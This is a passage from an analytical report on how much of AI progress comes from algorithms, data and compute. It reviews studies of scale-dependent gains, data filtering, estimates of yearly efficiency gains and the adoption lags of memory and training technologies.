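They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, none larger than 29 million weights. As compute C increased, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows as

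f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.089) ≈ C^0.25

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, only slightly better than the older version's, so the gain from its newer parts barely changes with compute.

The second change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Under OpenAI's Kaplan rule of 2020, which favored larger models, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of 2022, the model would be 2.8 times as large and the developer would use 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from switching to the newer rule with a formula, without training any models for this step. The calculated gain is 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and over 40× at 10²⁵.

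They extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the budget for 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are calculated with logarithms.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
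| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The original estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total, and better data might explain part of the difference.

The total is less certain than the finding that the two changes account for most of it. An earlier version of the paper, listed by the ICML conference, gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the present figure. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect on the total. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, though the two changes still account for most of the gain.

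The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate but found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Their training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the study provides little evidence about designs meant for long texts.

### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

An algorithmic gain that grows with compute can distort measurements of yearly progress. Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers once, changes nothing else for years, and keeps using more compute. Each year, its models get further ahead of what an LSTM could do with the same compute. A comparison with LSTMs would therefore show steady algorithmic progress, even though the developer's algorithms have not changed since the switch.

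Gundlach and colleagues apply this to a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of increasing size. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models show no growth when measured against ordinary dense transformers, because the researchers assume that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

The fitted exponents account for most of the 63%. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute C as about C^0.28. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gain rises by a factor of 5^0.28, or 57% a year, without any new ideas.

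The right baseline for a developer deciding what to adopt next is the best method it already uses. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM will keep growing with compute, but every large developer already uses transformers.

The finding of zero progress against dense transformers is less certain than the argument behind it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong post about the MIT study, cites another paper and reads from it a gain of 3× for models that use an eighth of their experts and 6× for those that use a thirty-second. To get the full benefit, these models need three and six times as much text per active weight, respectively, as a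 dense model. Li and colleagues' lower figure of about 1.4× does not contradict these estimates, because their test held total weights fixed. If the larger estimates are right, models have progressed even against the dense baseline.

### Crossing model recipes with training data

The MIT researchers cite a September 2026 study by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han that experimented with training data, which the MIT experiments did not cover. Patel and Han chose one publicly documented training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully selected.

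Loss is an unfair measure when the training data differ, because a model does best on text like its training text, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and measured how much less compute each newer recipe or data set needed to reach a given score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

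Patel and Han report that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent. At one budget, adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The compute savings were less independent than the effects on scores. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, but when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, they measured a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is about a third of the product, as in the MIT study.

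The choice of tests also affected the results. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests mainly use ordinary English prose, so tests of programming or law might rank the collections differently. The uncertainty in the recipes' gains is also larger than the stated error margins, because the researchers could not tune every setting for every recipe.

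The experiment was also too small to show much of the benefit of better recipes. Many changes since 2019 prevent training from failing in very large models or make longer texts feasible to process. Patel and Han consider these benefits more important than saving compute, because they let developers use amounts of compute that would otherwise have been impractical. Their study also excluded reinforcement learning, synthetic data and text written by paid experts.

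### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to larger data sets that match the tasks models are tested on, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Millidge also cites the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have around $1 billion in revenue. He believes most of that revenue comes from AI developers.

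Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience. Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of data, because the models also differ in training compute. Patel and Han's experiment supports his claim more directly for small models and easy tests. But the person who shared his essay on LessWrong now says, in the comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that the essay's title overclaims and that compute is the main driver of progress.

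Data could also explain a large improvement in test scores without explaining the 22,000-fold estimate, which is based on loss. Training on the kinds of question that appear on a test can raise a model's score far more than it improves general text prediction.

In 2019, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and a small open program called nanochat now produces a model with similar test scores for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from more efficient code and 8× from better data. Byrnes says he is not an expert, but like Patel and Han he gives data a larger role than learning methods.

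### Why data filtering loses value in large runs

Much of the progress in training data has come from filtering out most of the web and training on the rest. DataComp-LM, a project for comparing filtering methods, gives researchers the same 240 trillion tokens of web text. Its organisers found that having a trained model choose the pages worked best. Their own selection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the organisers claim a tenfold efficiency gain for this selection, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

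Such a strict filter leaves too little text for the largest models. Matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take almost nine passes over DataComp-LM's selection, but repeated text works nearly as well as fresh text for only four passes. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same trade-off in models trained on images and captions. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best in short runs but did worse than keeping 40% in runs 20 times as long.

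Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether enough compute could make filtering unnecessary. They trained models on either a 670-million-token sample of the DataComp-LM pool or one of five filtered versions of that sample. For a model with 15 million weights, four of the five filtered versions looked likely to stay better than the unfiltered text however long training lasted. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

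Large models even benefited from some text that looks worthless, such as web pages with their words in random order. A model with 330 million weights trained with these pages added eventually beat the same model trained without them. A shuffled sentence still places "France" near "Paris", which may be enough for a large model to learn that they are connected.

The more text there is, the longer a model must train before unfiltered data becomes better than filtered data. For a model with a billion weights, this took about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. From such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240 trillion tokens would become better than RefinedWeb, a filtered version that keeps about 13% of the text, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for the largest pre-training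 runs. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates to 24,000 times as much text, and it applies only to dense models without later training.

The gain from filtering therefore shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's grows. Patel and Han acknowledge that, for this reason, their 12.0× figure for data may be too high for a leading developer.

### Whether large gains are rare, and whether they come from data

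| | Study of model design | Study of recipes and data |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure | Loss | Scores on ten easy tests |
| Compute in experiments | Up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP | Up to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Main result | 3,360×, mostly from two changes | 12.0× from data, 3.7× from recipes |
| Extrapolation | About five orders of magnitude | None for the main result |
| Left out | Experiments on data; reinforcement learning | Switch to the transformer; synthetic data; reinforcement learning |

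The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their result excludes the switch to transformers, the largest change in the MIT study. They also chose the best balance of model size and text for every combination, which removed the gain from the Chinchilla rule. For the smaller refinements that remained, the MIT study found a gain of 1.33× to 2.7×, and Patel and Han found 3.7×. Byrnes also excludes the two large changes and guesses that learning methods have improved by less than 10× since 2018.

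Together, the results suggest that design has progressed through many small refinements and an occasional change that helps larger models more than smaller ones. Data improved throughout 2019–2025, though not every new dataset was better than the last.

The record contains only two large changes, so it is a poor guide to when the next one will come. One reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argued that software alone would bring only slow progress, since everything except those two changes had achieved little. Another replied that if two changes produced most of the gain, nobody can know what a third would do.

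### What scarce compute hides

When compute is scarce, developers have more trouble recognising a method whose benefit depends on scale. Suppose a new design's gain over the transformer grows with compute as C^0.25, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, and would reach 4× in a full training run. In a test with a thousandth of the compute, the gain would be about 5.5 times smaller, or 0.73×. The new design would look worse than the transformer, and a developer who ran only that test would probably drop it.

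Testing at several scales would reveal the trend, but this takes a lot of compute. Running both designs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the full budget would use 22% as much compute as the final run. A developer short of chips can test fewer ideas this way than one with plenty. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

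Limited compute also makes such a method less valuable once a developer has found it. With a tenth of the compute for its final run, the developer would gain only about 2.2× instead of 4×. Forethought uses figures from the earlier version of the MIT study to show how much this could have mattered in the past. The estimated gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400× at the compute developers actually used. It would have been 155×, mostly from the transformer, if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

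Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as compute grows. With today's compute budgets, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. A compute shortage might therefore delay the discovery of such a method rather than prevent it. Developers could still find it once they can run larger tests, when it would also be more valuable.

Better filtering is less vulnerable to a compute shortage, because its benefits appear in small experiments. A shortage would also keep filtering useful for longer. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach Mohri and colleagues' crossing point in a little under five years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take more than eight.

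## Estimates of the yearly gain from released models

Researchers have used released models to estimate how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. These models include the very large ones that experiments on past gains leave out. For each model, researchers need the release date, a measure of capability and the amount of training compute. Developers often keep the amount of compute secret, and capability tests stop being useful once models score close to the maximum.

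### Drawing a line through past models

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to them. Hernandez and Brown did something similar for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

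Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimate depends on the performance target chosen. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If the target is hard, early models might never reach it on any realistic budget, and better methods then seem to explain almost everything.

A statistical model fitted to all the data avoids choosing a level. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose first author was Anson Ho of Epoch AI, used this approach for models from 2012 to 2023. It took the usual loss equation, with N weights and D tokens, and replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow every year:

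N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the release year, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are growth rates fitted to the data. A model from 2023 therefore counts as if it had more weights and more text than it did. The estimated gain was about 3× a year. A later recalculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho acknowledges that such fits need a lot of data and assume a scaling equation that is unlikely to be exactly right.

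### From test scores to a yearly rate

Most tests cover only a narrow range of ability, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and s sets how steeply scores rise on a given test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

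The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated the yearly gain in three steps:

1. Find k from families of models that one developer trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family, only compute should affect capability. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.
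2. Use that k to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Calculate how far compute could fall before it cancelled that rise. The answer is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability. Better methods and data add another 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the 0.55 measured. On this estimate, compute contributed about as much as better methods and data.

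The weak point is k, which depends on only 12 models, four from each family.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A lower k raises the estimate because compute then accounts for less of the past improvement and b for more, and because each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. Rounding also matters, since putting the table's rounded figures for Llama 3.1 into the formula gives 28× instead of 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

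The paper also tests other ways of estimating the gain on much the same data. Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7× to 3.5× a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20×. Lines drawn through the models that used the least compute at each level of capability gave a median of 10×, but individual lines ranged from 2× to 400×.

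Extrapolating a yearly gain from two models can give a badly wrong estimate when they were released close together. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For every fifth point on its scale, he drew a line through the models that reached that score with the least training compute. The median line showed a gain of 16× a year. An average that gave more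 weight to the levels Scher considered more reliable showed 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

The estimated yearly gain was 17× for models scoring at least 30, 30,000× for those scoring at least 45, and 2× for those scoring at least 50. At the 40-point level, leaving out a single model could change the estimate from about 16× to anywhere between 8.5× and 17,000×.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models known for using too much compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Scher removed both, and the average fell only to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted this but preferred the median. Their predictions were also similar. Scher expected that, a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's release, the model needing the least compute to match it would use 20 times less, and the critic expected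 about 13 times less.

Scher's estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve through better methods at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked with today's compute, and nobody has trained models that way.

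Catching up can be faster because followers can train on the first model's outputs, may learn how its developer achieved a capability, and know that the capability is possible. Catch-up progress lets a company with few chips match last year's best models, but building next year's best model depends on frontier progress.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a large difference between the two. They analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their regression separated the effects of compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

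Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5× a year. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold, helped by individual companies' proprietary methods. But compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Their training compute had grown about 5,000-fold, which was enough by itself to account for the whole improvement at the frontier.

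*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best results achieved with a given amount of pre-training compute changed slowly. The study used several thousand versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the best scores of earlier models at each level of compute predicted the best scores of later ones with an error below 2%. In mathematics, however, the attainable score kept rising. The results on those four tests are hard to reconcile with tenfold yearly gains in general ability, but they are compatible with large gains in particular skills.

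### The main estimates compared

Ho reviewed these methods and their problems in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, though he added that the guess might change from day to day. His review also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Source | Method | Models released | Yearly gain | Range |
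|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to loss | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | Not given in Ho's review | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Capability scale, with k from model families | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Capability against compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
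| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects | 2022–2025 | About 3.5× (calculated above) | None given |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | Scher's overall view: 20×, 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Judgement | Recent progress | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The rows cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper covers pre-training only, while most of the others include some gains from later training. Older figures are also still used. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its rate of algorithmic progress from a 2024 study.

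### Bias from unequal laboratories

The 2024 paper assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption could bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text, the calculation attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, and the estimate is too low. If better methods instead let laboratories use less text, the estimate is too high.

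Whitfill simulated both cases with the amounts of text and release years in the original data. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

A comparison with experiments suggests that the bias could be large. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement divided by β, the exponent for how loss falls with more text. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the 2024 paper's fit. If the experiments are right and nothing else differs, the paper overstated the rate about ninefold, and a gain of 3× a year would shrink to 13% a year (e^(ln 3/9) ≈ 1.13). Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models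 in its data.

Ho has accepted that the criticism is potentially devastating for his 2024 estimate. Newer studies avoid part of the problem. The Rosetta method estimates k within families of models that share the same methods. Mertens and colleagues allow each major developer its own level of efficiency, and found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. After allowing for developer and release date, models in the top tenth for efficiency were still at least 41 times as efficient as those in the bottom tenth. These remaining differences could still bias the result if companies choose how much compute to use based on how well a method is working. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, now agree that observational data alone will not resolve the question.

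### Three quantities called algorithmic progress

Three well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at 3× to 4× a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that they measure different things, which would mean they don't independently confirm one another. Ho's 2024 estimate is for the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also includes more efficient use of hardware. The third, from a study of prices, is for the fall in the cost of running a model after training.

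Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of about 4× counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed during training, then drop to 40% when it buys more chips and communication between them becomes harder. Engineers who restore the rate to 60% could call this a 1.5× gain, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips would overstate the company's progress. Much of this work may only prevent losses, judging by figures that one commenter collected. A single chip achieved 30% of its peak speed in 2019, and the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 achieved 38–43%.

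Byrnes guesses that the smaller refinements to learning methods since 2018 have given a total gain of less than 10×, which works out at about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer texts and reinforcement learning separately, so this figure is not directly comparable with the estimates above. Some readers object that reinforcement learning belongs in the total, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. Others point out that Amodei was describing the present rate, which could be faster than in the past. Byrnes acknowledges that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

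### Compute that the estimates miss

Distilled models appear to need little compute to train because researchers usually count only the compute used for the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, an apparent gain of more than 30×.

Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled. Including them changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×, but companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the main sample probably still contained some distilled models. Scher argues that distilled models belong in a measure of catch-up progress, because followers can learn from existing models. Counting only a distilled model's own training compute is misleading when measuring frontier progress.

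Reinforcement learning (RL) causes a similar problem. Most compute estimates cover only pre-training, and companies publish little about how much compute they use afterwards. Scher believes that later training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data, but notes that Grok 4 used a lot more. If a developer used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, an estimate that left out RL would make the model look twice as efficient as it was.

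Models trained to reason also use more compute each time they answer. Scher checked his result with two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40× gain per year. But the newer model writes far more tokens before it answers and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

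### Training for the test

Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the tests. Part of the measured gain would then be of little use for other work. Scher's critic raised this objection and also warned that test questions may leak into training data over time.

Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing tests on which leading laboratories had published results with tests on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group. With k at 0.168, that is equivalent to about twice the training compute. This is a total gap that could build up over several years, so it would not halve the yearly rate.

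The difference could also plausibly be due to chance, with an average p-value of 0.22. This does not rule out the effect, because the comparison used only 19 tests, and training for one test may improve scores on similar ones. Ho thinks the result should make people slightly more sceptical of fast estimates.

### What falling prices add

Prices are another way to measure efficiency, because companies publish them even when they keep training compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. This matters for reasoning models, which can have a low price per token but use many more tokens. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science and mathematics. Results for programming were similar but much less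 certain, since they came from only 19 models.

Prices can fall because of competition and cheaper hardware as well as better methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked at models with openly released weights, which any company can run and which should therefore sell for close to their cost. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3× a year. The rate depended heavily on capability. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group.

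Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and produced longer reasoning. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per run.

The price of running a model can fall whether its training compute rises or falls, so a lower price does not show how much less compute the model took to train. Suppose a developer halves the number of weights and trains on four times as much text. Each token then costs about half as much to produce, but training takes twice the compute. If better methods instead let the developer use a third of the weights and a third of the text, running costs fall to a third and training compute to a ninth.

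Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. A commenter objected that distillation should bring only a one-off saving. Byrnes replied that better teacher models keep producing better student models, so each year a smaller model can reach a given score. If he is right, the fall in prices partly reflects the growing compute used for the largest models, and would slow if that growth slowed. Scher treats the price data as a small reason to lower his estimate of the yearly gain in training efficiency.

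Prices are better evidence about the shortage of chips for serving users. A gain of 3× a year at fixed quality means that after a year the same chips can do about three times as much of the same work, but they can't necessarily run the newest models for three times as many people.

### How much weight the trend can bear

A steady background gain in training efficiency is likely, because several methods and a direct comparison of two models all show one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, and Ho converts that difference into a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The size of the yearly gain is uncertain by about a factor of ten, and the higher estimates mostly describe models catching up with the frontier. None of the estimates shows that frontier models could keep improving at the same speed if their compute stopped growing.

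This uncertainty affects whether developers would see a new method as a breakthrough or as routine work. A method that cuts training compute threefold is worth 19 months of ordinary progress if efficiency normally improves 2× a year, 6 months at 10× and just over 3 months at 50×.

The trend also doesn't show when a larger advance is coming. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast made that September, just as the first reasoning models appeared, would have underestimated progress over the following year. In simulations, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate two to three months after it began, but it gave a false alarm in 38% of trials where the rate didn't change. Even a perfect version would detect only gains from techniques already used in released models.

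## How earlier breakthroughs spread and what they did to demand

The computing shortage may end in 2028, so a method that takes ten years to spread would come too late to ease it. Past advances in memory and software show how long adoption has usually taken and whether demand for hardware fell afterward.

### Five kinds of memory

HBM spread quickly by its industry's standards. Ma and Patterson date the first generation to 2013. AMD used it in a graphics card in 2015, and Nvidia put the second generation in its V100 data centre processor in 2017. New generations followed in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026, so each improvement to a memory that already had buyers took one to three years.

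Three-dimensional flash, which stacks memory cells in layers, took about a decade to spread. Toshiba described the idea at a conference in 2007, Samsung began mass production in 2013, and layered cells made up most of the industry's output only from about 2017. Makers had to stop production lines to convert them, which contributed to a flash shortage in 2016 and 2017. Supply then eased, and prices fell sharply over the next two years. Any new memory made on converted DRAM or flash lines could cause the same temporary loss of output.

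Micron's Hybrid Memory Cube competed with HBM and, like HBM, stacked DRAM chips on a logic chip. Micron showed a prototype in 2011, and Fujitsu used the memory in supercomputers from 2015, but Micron abandoned it in 2018 in favor of HBM and fast graphics memory. Both designs worked, so a successful prototype was not enough to predict which one would prevail.

In 2015, Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, the memory that Intel sold as Optane, and described it as up to 1,000 times as fast as flash. Intel's first data centre drives, in 2017, responded only about ten times as fast as flash drives, partly because the drive's connection added delay. The memory was slower than DRAM and more expensive than flash, and it never sold in large enough volumes to become cheap. Micron gave it up in 2021 and Intel in 2022.

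Magnetic memory still has no large market. Researchers presented working test chips in 2000, and the American company Freescale sold the first product in 2006. Twenty years later, most buyers make small, specialised devices.

### Five advances in training

Software can spread much faster. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built important language models with it. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text took 11 months to reach another leading developer, Meta. The first Llama models appeared in February 2023, and the largest had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the 20 tokens per weight that the rule recommends.

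Those Llama models also used part of the code for FlashAttention, which researchers had published nine months earlier. FlashAttention calculates attention in small blocks that fit in the processor's SRAM, so the processor rarely has to write intermediate results to HBM and read them back. It gives the same answers as ordinary attention, apart from tiny rounding differences, and developers could adopt it without changing their models.

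Mixture of experts took about seven years to spread from research to Google's flagship models. Google researchers published the modern version in January 2017 and trained very large research models with it by 2021, but Google first described a flagship model, Gemini 1.5, as a mixture of experts in February 2024. Developers first had to stop routers from sending most tokens to a few experts. The usual remedy, a penalty added to the training objective, could make the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding a correction to each expert's score instead, lowering the correction when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. DeepSeek also had to schedule communication between chips to overlap with calculation.

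DeepSeek-V3's developers say they were also the first to show that 8-bit training worked on an extremely large model. Nvidia, Arm and Intel had proposed the number formats 27 months earlier, in September 2022. IBM researchers had trained much smaller networks with 8-bit numbers in 2018, six years before DeepSeek-V3.

| Advance | First paper or demonstration | First product, or first known use in a leading model | Lag | What followed |
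|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 2015, AMD | 2 years | In Nvidia's main data centre processor by 2017 |
| Three-dimensional flash | 2007 | 2013, Samsung | 6 years | Most flash output from about 2017 |
| Hybrid Memory Cube | 2011 | 2015, Fujitsu | 4 years | Abandoned in 2018 |
| 3D XPoint | 2015 | 2017, Intel | 2 years | Abandoned in 2021–2022 |
| Magnetic memory | 2000 | 2006, Freescale | 6 years | Specialised uses only |
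| Transformer | June 2017 | 2018, OpenAI and Google | About 1 year | The basis of today's language models |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | February 2024, Google | 7 years | Used in Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 |
| 8-bit training | September 2022 | December 2024, DeepSeek | 27 months | Now common |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | February 2023, Meta | 9 months | Built into standard training software from 2023 |
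| Chinchilla rule | March 2022 | February 2023, Meta | 11 months | Many developers now train on far more text than it recommends |

The median lag is about one year for the training methods and four years for the memories. The two successful memories then took another two to four years to reach wide use. The training methods that changed only code or settings spread within about a year. The two slower methods needed new hardware support or years of work on stability.

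### How little ten cases can prove

Two of the five memories reached wide use in computing. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 5% to 85%. They are not random, because people remember a memory technology if it succeeded or if a large company promoted it for years. Few people remember Micron's NVDRAM, which was about as fast as DRAM and kept its data without power. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, recall that it attracted a lot of attention at a 2023 chip conference. A year later Micron had not turned it into a product and did not show it.

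The five training methods are an even worse sample. They are on the list because leading developers use them, so they can't show how often a promising method is adopted. Their adoption dates are also uncertain, because companies with closed models may have used a method before this became public, which would make the true lag between publication and adoption shorter.

Leaving out technologies that have not yet been adopted makes the typical lag look too short. Ma and Patterson note that researchers conceived processing-in-memory several decades ago, and it would add a very long lag to the table if it succeeded now. One cause of such delays is that the established technology keeps improving. Koch and Patel describe how many engineers expected silicon transistors to work poorly with gates shorter than about 10 nanometres, and hoped to replace the silicon with sheets a few atoms thick. Intel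 then built a good silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate. Koch and Patel argue that chipmakers will not risk a new and complex technology while an alternative remains.

The sample is still enough to show that a new kind of memory can become a product in less than a decade, and that a working product can fail to find a market. Going from first silicon to wide use in under four years would be unusual.

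### DeepSeek and the January 2025 sell-off

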